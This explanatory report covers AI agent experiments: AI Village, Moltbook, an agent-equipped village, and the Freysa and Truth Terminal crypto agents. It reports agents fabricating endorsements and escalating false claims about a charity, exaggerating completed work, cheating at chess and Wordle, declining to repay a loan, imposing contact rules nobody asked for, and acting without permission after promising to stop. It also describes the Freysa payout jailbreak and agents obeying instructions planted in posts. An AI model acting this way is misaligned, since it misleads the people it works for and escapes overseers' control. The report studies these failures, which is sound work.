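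For the poverty goal, the agents built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International, an anti-hunger charity, declined in two messages, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that this counted as "social proof".

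In successive emails, Opus 4.1 claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had adopted it, and then that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, quotes a version in which Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million people. Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the "social proof" in its memory file the whole time, but based its emails on the "social proof".

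The Claude agents also invented claims when no colleague had misled them. In emails promoting a daily puzzle game, most of them were accurate for the first five to ten messages, then added imaginary teachers, testimonials and user numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful, and Sage named it the most honest agent so far. It may have sent too few to start inventing claims, though GPT-5 also sent only seven and made up endorsements.

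Sage also tried to measure how often agents mislead people on purpose. In November 2025 it had not noticed any clear cases. Tekofsky and her colleagues then went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for a review she published in February 2026. They found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. The figure omits the Heifer emails because the reasoning behind them showed no intention to deceive. The share of emails with false claims, which was more than half for the Claude agents' outreach, is more useful to anyone thinking of letting an agent write to customers.

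### Do model families have characters?

Tekofsky sorts the agents' habits by the company behind the model. Claude agents did best on nearly every goal but exaggerated what they had done. Opus 4, for example, claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. OpenAI's agents drifted away from the goal, often to work on spreadsheets. Google's Gemini agents gave up or treated small setbacks as disasters.

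Cheating also varied by developer. In a chess tournament in December 2025, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a strong chess program, choose their moves. According to AI Village, only the Claude agents refused to use it. AI Village also caught GPT-5.5 cheating at the word game Wordle in 2026.

Some of these habits changed from one generation to the next. o3 made up a phone and a budget for itself, but GPT-5.2 made up nothing similar. o3 also insisted on being in charge. In August 2026, Sage rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the least bossy agent in the Village and DeepSeek-V3.2 the most bossy.

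Sage normally runs one copy of each model, with one memory, so it's hard to tell whether a habit comes from the model or from what happened to that copy. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which Sage also ran in a second scaffold. Binksmith noticed no major difference in ability between the two copies over four months.

The two copies of Opus 4.5 did differ in how they treated the other agents. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* scores 16 agents on how often they direct others per hour, with negative scores for those that mostly take directions. One copy scored +0.3 and the other −0.2. Eleven of the other 14 agents fall within that range, whichever company made them. At least on this trait, the scaffold and a copy's history can matter as much as the model.

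### The same fundraiser a year later

On 2 April 2026, Sage set the Village's first goal again, with an almost identical kickoff message (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). It again assigned four agents, this time Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the older models played a role-playing game in another chat room. The four agents made a 29-page website, two videos and a trivia quiz, and raised about a quarter as much money as the 2025 group.

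| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510, from 17 donors |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Agents | Four, with three replacements along the way | Four, with two more in the last days |
| Hours the Village ran | 66 | 93 |
| Raised per hour | $30 | $5.50 |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Approaching strangers | No rule against it | Only with Sage's approval |

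Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in donations from 2025 to 2026 mainly to the audience. Most of the 2025 money came from viewers, and in 2026 people were less keen to follow along. They could no longer join in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on social networks where they had just spent a week. On one of these, a blogging platform called ClawPrint, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An appeal to an agent could raise money only if the agent passed it on to a person who could donate. A viewer known as Minuteandone noticed the problem and suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF", using the charity's French initials. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

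Kozobarich puts more of the blame on the agents' priorities. They worried that people would not trust an AI with money, so they put more work into showing that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. She grants that finding donors was hard for them. Sage did not introduce a tool for requesting permission to contact strangers until the thirteenth day, and a fault in the tool lost that day's requests.

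For much of the drive, the agents were also trying to beat the wrong record, because they had mistaken a figure of $232 on an old page for the 2025 total. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, announced that the team had beaten it with $235 from six donors, and asked readers for another $15. Four days later Binksmith told them the true total. The mistake probably had little effect on fundraising. The agents raised $300 in the 12 days before the correction, or $25 a day, and another $210 in the ten days after it, or $21 a day.

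Tekofsky thinks it is obvious that the 2025 models were not better fundraisers. She is probably right, but the drive doesn't show it, since websites and videos are not evidence that anybody found them persuasive. Sage could have learned more by asking the older agents in the other room to raise money at the same time. Both teams would have faced the same public under the same rules, though they might have competed for the same few donors.

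The agents still got some help after the chat closed. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also pointed out truncated links and a misleading thank-you letter generator, and the agents fixed both problems quickly once they knew about them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the network blockade

Gemini 2.5 Pro has often mistaken its own errors for software bugs. During the 2025 merchandise contest, it spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures in its memory as software errors, so it interpreted later misclicks the same way. Other agents also made this mistake, and in September 2025 they found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. In December, Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction" of supposed system faults. Binksmith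 told it that agents' own input errors caused the great majority of such problems, and it agreed to drop the project.

By June 2026 the agent was blaming a worse culprit, an adversary that it had concluded was blocking its internet connection. It was trying to install Hyphanet, a network for publishing things that are hard to censor, so that it could post a manifesto about its "hostile" environment. It took almost anything as proof of the adversary. When a web search for firewall software worked normally, the agent wrote that its precise wording had slipped past the adversary's keyword filter.

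On 22 June, Sage asked every other agent to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for help in dismantling the firewall on its own computer.
2. Several agents told it to leave the firewall alone and test the connection first.
3. GPT-5.4 tried Hyphanet's download page and found that it loaded. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections in the firewall's log were routine.
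4. Gemini 2.5 Pro fetched a web page with a typed command and did a trial run of a software installation. Both worked.
5. It withdrew its theory in the chat and installed Hyphanet the same afternoon.

AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that it took nine minutes to talk Gemini 2.5 Pro down. The model could have run the same two tests weeks earlier, but its notes already contained an explanation for its failures, and each new failure seemed to confirm it. The other agents had no such notes. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would develop the same pattern. Starting one with an empty memory would be an easy way to find out.

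A week later, the agent still had the correction in its memory and accepted goals again, but it was no better at achieving them. It now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. In November 2026 it reported that a project's search function and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its way of testing them was flawed.

### What the agents write down for later

Village agents write a lot for their own later sessions and for agents that join later. In December 2025 they finished an 11,000-word "Memory Management Protocol". They have also left essays, handoff notes, onboarding guides and poems. Opus 4.6 built what it calls a memory palace, with 44,363 rooms of events, conversations and reflections. AI Village compares the palace to a hall of mirrors because many of the memories are distorted or missing.

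Kozobarich finds that the agents seldom go back to the Village's records. They write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and they write up lessons that they later relearn from scratch. Sage gave them a tool that answers questions about the Village's past, but they still make little use of the record. According to Binksmith, an agent sometimes drops from its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

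Information that survives when an agent shortens its memory can still mislead. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on an agent social network were mostly having circular conversations with themselves, and it sensibly listed the threads to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it kept the instruction but changed the reason, describing the threads as dangerous and claiming that avoiding them prevented "context collapse within the simulation". Avoiding the threads was still a good idea, but an agent reading that note could not have known that the danger was imaginary.

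### July to November 2026

On 6 July, Sage changed the format and gave each of 22 agents a different goal to pursue for eight hours a day over at least two weeks. AI Digest describes Claude Opus 4.8's goal as helping all the others achieve theirs. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists Gemini's goal as winning followers on a site called delve.town.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had often given up in 2025, had written more than 3,000 chapters of serial fiction by mid-October and more than 4,400 poems by 6 November. The model was the same as in 2025, so the change must have come from its circumstances. Writing needs almost no clicking, and Claude Opus 4.8 published the work, fixed plot contradictions and renamed chapters with duplicate titles. These counts are a poor measure of quality, since the agent rewrote one of the poems at least 23 times.

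In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took a loan on a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, and decided not to repay it. The loan was in play money, so the lender lost no real money. The GPT-5.6 agents, by contrast, set themselves stricter limits on contacting anyone than Sage had. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna (a different agent from the shopkeeper Luna), filled its memory with rules against messaging others, although its goal was outreach to other AI agents.

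On 11 November the agents began a joint project, a live census of the world's AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's job was to publish changes, but only with explicit permission. It published changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of the change's twelve items. GPT-6 Astra, another of the agents, told Gemini several times to stop, and each time Gemini promised to do nothing more. Gemini then acted on a permission meant for another agent.

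## Moltbook: a social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and accepted agents from anyone, unlike the AI Village, whose single operator chooses every agent. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. The site resembles Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes, but only agents may post and humans may only read. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* reports that Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping start-up, built the site in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code.

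Within days, agents on the site had announced a religion, discussed whether they were conscious and called for the end of humanity. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves beyond human control. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of the content the agents wrote without human direction, and whether the agents together behave like a society.

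### How an agent joins and why it keeps posting

An operator first tells the agent to read an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The agent registers itself and receives a link for the operator and an access key, which works like a password. According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the operator then claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. This ties the account to a person, but it doesn't show who writes the posts. In late February Moltbook added a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to prove that the user is a machine.

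The instruction file also tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, a study from the University of Passau, describe what happens next:

1. The heartbeat wakes the agent, which checks how long ago it last visited Moltbook.
2. If enough time has passed, it downloads a second checklist from Moltbook's server.
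3. It works through that list, which means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.
4. It records the time of the visit.

Moltbook cut the interval from the original four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Because agents download the checklist again on each visit, the company can change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file.

An agent on this loop can post for weeks without a human prompt, but people still influence what it writes. The operator usually gives it a personality file. Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, including something the agent had helped "your human" with and a discussion of life as an agent. An agent that posts questions about its own existence may therefore be following a suggestion.

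### How many agents there were

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in its first days and 2.6 million by 12 February. On 1 October it reported 2.92 million, but listed only 214,000 of them as verified and linked to a person. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. One person could register thousands of agents with a short program.

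Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 120,811 agents posted between 27 January and 9 March, less than 5% of the number registered by mid-February. They also found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms (groups of accounts under one controller). That doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a biography nor a profile picture.

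*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports evidence of at least one such group. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments collected up to 5 February, and posted nearly all of them on that day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, but the most likely explanation for the timing is still a single script working down a list of posts.

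### Who wrote the viral posts?

The founding post of the religion, Crustafarianism, announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". A thread titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge" complained that humans had used agents as slaves. There were good reasons to doubt that agents had come up with these posts themselves. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. An operator could also tell an agent what to write. Researchers have shown that many agents follow instructions they find in posts, so people other than the operator can direct an agent too.

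Li, of Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish human from machine initiative. A heartbeat should produce posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular posts and has no practical upper limit.

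Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, which gives four intervals with a mean of four hours.

| Agent | Intervals in hours | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3.5, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.13 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 5.8 | 5.8 ÷ 4 = 1.44 |

The irregular agent's intervals differ from the mean by 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 10 hours. The squares of these differences average 33.4, and the square root of 33.4 is 5.8.

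Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for the test. Of these, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral topics and looked up how its author was classified. Li also compared how common each topic was before and after a 44-hour shutdown in early February that followed the security breach. When the site came back, all access keys had been reset.

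| Topic | Timing of first author | Share of content before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
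| "My human" | Not classed | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classed | 0.75% to 0.48% | Unclear |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". No topic started with an agent in the autonomous class, but that is weak evidence because few agents were in that class. The chance that four classifiable authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

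The search terms were also broad, including "awareness" and "existence". The supposed origin of the consciousness story was a post comparing error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks such a sophisticated text suggests a human writer, but language models produce such comparisons easily.

### What a regular timer can hide

The test can misclassify agents in both directions. An operator can write a manifesto, or an instruction to promote a certain coin, and let the heartbeat post it every four hours. The account would look fully autonomous even though a person had chosen every word. Li concedes that operators could imitate a heartbeat but thinks the effort would deter them, although a scheduled script makes it almost effortless.

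Conversely, an agent that nobody prompts can look irregular because it may wake and decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation over a long run is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. To fall below 0.5, it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

The shutdown distorts the measure further. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than one second, so the 44-hour gap apparently stayed in the data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during the shutdown, would have 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, with a mean of 4.54 hours and a standard deviation of 4.62 hours. Its score would be 1.02, and Li's test would class it as human-influenced. An agent that followed the change to a 30-minute heartbeat on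 5 February would have looked even more irregular.

Li's own figures fit this suspicion. Among agents active from 3 to 6 February, just after the shutdown, 47.9% counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. Short windows and new arrivals may explain part of the difference.

Irregular timing alone is not evidence that a human is typing. Of the 100 busiest persistent accounts in the Passau data, 99 had irregular timing, yet most acted at intervals of a few minutes or less, in bursts too fast for a person to type. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

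Since nobody knows for certain which posts people wrote, Li uses the shutdown as a natural experiment. Operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular agents have attentive humans behind them. However, agents that came back this quickly had probably posted before the shutdown, so the 44-hour gap would have made their timing look more irregular. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that agents on timers resumed first, which contradicts this reading.

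In two further comparisons, timing was unrelated to whether posts contained promotional or formulaic language and to what kind of X account the operator had. Li interprets this as a sign that each measure captures a different kind of human influence. It also means that no measure besides timing supports the classification.

The falls in prevalence also do not establish who wrote the posts, since the novelty may have worn off for both operators and agents. "My human" became almost four times rarer, although Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own suggestions.

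The open database, the faked screenshots and the 12-second gaps are therefore better evidence of human involvement than the coefficient of variation. They show that people could and did stage some of what the public saw. It is unknown how much of the rest agents wrote without prompting. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that it may contain errors.

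### Few replies, and fewer returned

The agents on Moltbook rarely held conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 60% of the posts received no comments. Of the posts that did, 91.4% had no comment from the post's author, and 85.6% had no replies to any comment. The median time to the first comment was 55 seconds. A model trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and the texts they answered, and found disagreement in only 0.01% of comments.

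*The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, by a separate American team (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers the first week. All three groups measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways. A link is one-way if agent A comments on B's post but B never comments on A's.

| Data collected up to | Posts | Links that go both ways | Depth of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February (American team) | 122,438 | 12.9% | 4 replies for every 100 comments |
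| 10 February (Tsinghua) | 226,938 | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments answer the post directly |
| 9 March (Passau) | 1,312,238 | 3.3% | 85.6% of threads without a reply to a comment |

The American team's figure is higher partly because it counted replies to comments as links, while the Tsinghua study counted only comments on posts. All three figures are below the 20% to 60% that the researchers cite for human networks. The comparison is rough because the 22% for Twitter refers to people following each other.

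The Passau data exaggerate how rarely agents replied to each other, for two reasons. First, the site's interface returned only part of the deeper comment threads, and the team collected full threads for just 7,243 posts. Second, the largest community held 63% of all posts, and 64% of those were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens, so about four in ten posts on the site were commands that nobody would expect to get a reply.

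### Does this count as a society?

Li and colleagues see some signs of a social network on Moltbook. Agents were on average 2.4 steps apart, and two agents linked to a third were often linked to each other, a pattern they compare to mature human networks. But one very busy commenter could produce much the same pattern. The best-connected account had up to 16,879 links in a network of 22,021 agents, and any two agents linked to the same account are at most two steps apart.

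A society also needs members who stay, deal with each other repeatedly and hold one another to some standard. Of the Moltbook agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were inactive by the end of the Passau team's 40-day period. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. On this evidence, Moltbook in its first weeks was more like a noticeboard than a society. The best candidate for a lasting group is a core of 140 agents in the American data, each linked to at least 49 of the others, but some of these agents broadcast comments to everyone.

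The checklist may explain part of this. Until about 1 March, it did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. Moltbook then made answering those replies the top priority and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, but the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13% over the four days the Passau team could still observe. Four days may have been too short for an effect to show.

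Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from six such edits that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. Their before-and-after comparisons have no control group, which matters in at least one case. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, such posts fell by 83% there, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that other posts fell by about 79% over the same period and that the ban can explain little of the drop.

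The characters in Smallville were more sociable than Moltbook's agents, but their designers had given them memories, daily plans and acquaintances, while Moltbook gave its agents a feed and a list of things to do.

### After Meta bought it

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta's AI research division, and existing users could keep their access for the time being. A Meta executive valued the site as a registry that ties agents to verified human owners.

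The site was still running in October, with a narrower range of authors and subjects. Exame analysed 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts had written 52% of those from June to September, up from 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase. Posts with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, and references to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. Li's search had found the religion in only about half a percent of early content, so Li and Exame must have used very different samples or search methods. Posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The most popular posts in September covered questions such as whether an approval should expire.

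### A village where every agent served a known person

Researchers studying Moltbook had to guess who was behind an agent. In June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California, gave participants personal agents and knew whose each one was, because its software had identified a ticket holder with a one-time code. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, written by the organisers, reports 239 agents and 4,866 messages from people to agents over four weeks, or about 20 messages per agent.

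People mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was or which talks suited them. The agents also looked for people their users might want to meet. Two agents negotiated first, and their users could start a chat only if both agents and then both users agreed. The system identified 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, which led to 147 chats. For accepted matches, the agents took a median of 4.9 seconds to negotiate, and the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree.

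On Moltbook, an agent could comment on thousands of posts without any person having to respond. In the village, people's consent limited what agents could start, and users were there to notice mistakes. One tester complained that the agent had invented an interesting summary of them and that they had no idea where it came from.

Problems still occurred when agents had known users. The agents together used up a shared supply of credits for model calls, although each was only helping its own user. Participants also created 82 agent personas to divide a $10,000 community fund among 35 proposals, including a sauna and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The personas judged the proposals by values their users had helped to write, but the users did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One user said their persona had voted much as they would have, and another corrected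 a vote.

The organisers had no comparison group, and people who live and eat together for a month meet each other anyway. The organisers also don't report whether any of the 147 chats led to a lasting friendship or project. For a later village, they would like to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two.

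## Freysa and Truth Terminal: agents that held cryptocurrency in public

Two agents became famous in 2024 because of money, whereas the agents on Moltbook and at Edge Esmeralda mostly exchanged messages. Freysa guarded a prize that anyone could win by persuading it to pay out. Truth Terminal, a bot on X, received $50,000 from an investor and far more in gifts from strangers. Neither was assigned to trade for profit, as the models in Alpha Arena later were.

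### Freysa's rules

Freysa opened to the public in late November 2024. Its developers gave it control of a pool of ether, a cryptocurrency, and told it in its prompt that if it sent the money it would "fail regardless of anything that is said". Anyone could pay to send it a message. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The developers put 70% of every fee into the pool. According to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the game's public code, the pool started at $3,000.

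Players posed as security auditors or made emotional appeals, and they lost their fees. After 481 refusals, a player using the name p0pular.eth won $47,316.05 with the next message. A total of 195 people played. The winner changed the agent's understanding of its payment function instead of arguing against the rule, so that using the function no longer seemed to break the rule. The prompt forbade sending money but relied on the model to recognise when it was doing so. A hard limit in the payment software would have avoided this weakness, but it would also have ended the game.

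### What a message cost and what it was worth

Message number n cost $10 × 1.0078^(n − 1), and the first n messages together cost $10 × (1.0078^n − 1) ÷ 0.0078. The last column of the table shows the fee divided by the pool, which is the chance of success a message needed to break even on average.

| Message | Fee | All fees so far | Pool ($3,000 plus 70% of fees) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
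| 1 | $10.00 | $10 | $3,007 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $21.58 | $1,506 | $4,054 | 0.53% |
| 250 | $69.22 | $7,661 | $8,363 | 0.83% |
| 482 | $419.82 | $52,961 | $40,073 | 1.05% |

The reported figures are higher. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* gives the last fee as $449.22, which is 7% more than the formula gives. Players paid in ether, so a rise in its price during the game could explain the difference. Seventy percent of the calculated fees is $37,073, and the starting money brings the pool to $40,073. Adding 7% makes it about $42,900, which is about $4,400 less than the winner received. The developers may have added money or put more than 70% of the fees into the pool.

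At the reported figures, the last message broke even if it had a 0.95% chance of winning, or about 1 in 105. Had the game gone on, the break-even chance would have levelled off near 1.1%. When a fee grows by 0.78% each time, all the fees paid so far add up to roughly the latest fee divided by 0.0078, and 70% of that is about 90 times the latest fee. Once the fee reached its ceiling, the break-even chance would have fallen, because the pool would have kept growing. A player with a good idea therefore had reason to pay $449, though most players probably overrated their ideas.

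There may have been a second way to win. ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge* reports that a timer started at the 150th message and reset with each new one. If it ran out, the last sender would get 10% of the pool and the other participants would share the rest. Ten percent of the final pool was $4,732, so a message with a 9.5% chance of being last would have covered its fee on average, without persuading the agent. SourcePulse reports that the timer started only after 1,500 attempts, in which case it never mattered.

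### Why 1 in 482 is not a failure rate

The 0.2% failure rate implied by Freysa's one payout in 482 messages is very uncertain. The game stopped at the first success, and even if every message had the same independent chance of success, a first success at message 482 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any chance between about 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 130.

The attempts were not independent either. ForkLog reports that earlier messages influenced the agent's replies. *Freysa AI Explained*, a blog post by the crypto payments company Plisio, says that only about the last ten messages fitted into the context window, but that is enough to link neighbouring attempts. The code and prompt were public, so players could also study how the agent worked before they paid.

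The attempts also differed in kind. If messages like the winner's succeeded nine times in ten and all others always failed, the record could still show 481 refusals and one payout, provided nobody thought of the winning approach until message 482. An operator who read that record as a 0.2% risk per message would probably lose the money to the first person who copied the trick. The count of 482 mostly reflects how long a crowd took to find an approach that worked, and the second round suggests that finding another was not very hard.

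### Later rounds and newer prize games

The developers ran four more contests over the following months and called the main rounds "Acts". onchainlu's *Freysa* reports that the first five contests paid out more than $103,000 in total.

| Round | What a winner had to do | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Act I | Get the agent to pay out | $47,316 |
| Act II | The same, with fees capped at $20 | $12,920 |
| Act III | Get the agent to say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages | $20,843 |
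| Meme Engine | Contribute to a guide to memes | $15,632 |
| Encyclopedia Galactica | Contribute to a collection of essential knowledge | $6,842 |

onchainlu describes all five as bounties for finding weaknesses in an AI. That fits the first two, in which the agent broke a rule and paid out about $60,000. According to The Block, the second winner used much the same method as the first. In Act III the developers hid the prompt and revealed it over seven days, but the agent had no rule against declaring love, and doing so was how the game was meant to end. The last two were writing contests with the agent as judge.

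Act IV, in February 2025, removed the human players from the conversation. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reports that people paid about 0.1 ether each to create AI "twins" of themselves. More than 1,200 twins then debated for a pool of over $200,000 on a private social network that was due to run for 18 days. Twins earned points for influencing each other, but their owners also earned points for recruiting new players, so people with large followings took an early lead. Owners also rewrote their twins' biographies to steer their posts. The leaderboard therefore reflected the owners' popularity and tactics as well as the twins' persuasiveness. Some players suspected that a well-known hacker had broken into the network, which the developers did not confirm.

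A Freysa token launched alongside the first game, and its market value soon far exceeded the prizes. onchainlu put that value at about $221 million in mid-February 2025, and Plisio put it at about $25 million in April 2026. Token holders had a financial interest in the publicity each new game brought.

The security company CrowdStrike ran a similar contest from 31 August to 29 September 2026, in which players had to outwit an AI called the Gatekeeper. Entry was free, so failed attempts did not fund the prize. On dev.fun, agents play poker for a prize pool made up of entry fees and sponsorship. Each run in its paid contest costs about $3 and consists of 1,000 hands against the same bot, which makes it a fairer test than Freysa's. But owners can buy as many runs as they like and only the best one counts, so someone who buys fifty can get lucky in one and beat a better agent that plays only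 once.

The OECD's database of AI incidents lists Freysa's first payout as harm to property. The entry, *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, is AI-generated, and its classification is doubtful because the developers had set the money aside for someone to win. The losing players did pay thousands of dollars in fees, but the terms were public.

### How Truth Terminal came about

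Truth Terminal began by accident. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, ran a website on which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other. Over some 9,000 conversations, they discussed topics from Buddhism to dissolving into the void. In one, they invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. According to Solana's *Slop World*, Ayrey then wanted a model that talked like him, so he trained one on his own exchanges with Claude. A mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The result was a crude, attention-seeking imitation of Ayrey that was fascinated by the goatse religion.

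The model was a version of Llama 70B, which Meta publishes for anyone to adapt. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says about 500 megabytes of text was enough to teach it his way of seeing the world. He gave it an X account in the summer of 2024.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was an early follower of the bot. When he offered a grant, the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model, $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, a better processor and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The Daily Dot wrote that the money went "to the bot—or to Ayrey", because nobody could tell whether the bot had any access to the wallet. Someone with access then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

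### The GOAT token

In October 2024, an anonymous developer created GOAT after the bot had posted repeatedly about a "Goatseus Maximus". GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people trade because of a joke. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it until the bot endorsed it. GOAT's market value had risen from $4,000 to $19 million when Squiffs wrote, and it later peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Solana. By April 2026 it had fallen to between $15 million and $18 million, according to Plisio, almost 99% below the peak.

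Other people started sending the bot their own coins, hoping it would mention them. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put its holdings at more than $500,000 in October 2024, and they soon passed a million dollars. The newsletter amistrongeryet points out that this wasn't trading profit from Andreessen's grant. It also warns against taking the coins' market value literally, because that figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If there are a billion coins and the last buyer paid 30 cents each for a hundred of them, the market value is $300 million, although that buyer spent $30. Someone trying to sell a large holding would push the price down.

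The bot's posts had become valuable, and people went to some lengths to get one. Solana reports that the bot once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. A hacker in Australia also broke into Ayrey's accounts and gambled the proceeds away in online casinos. In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the bot enter into contracts through human custodians.

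### What Ayrey approved

Andreessen's own firm called the bot autonomous, and *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) says that the bot generates its content "independently". The claim of autonomy needs to be checked separately for the bot's posts and for its money.

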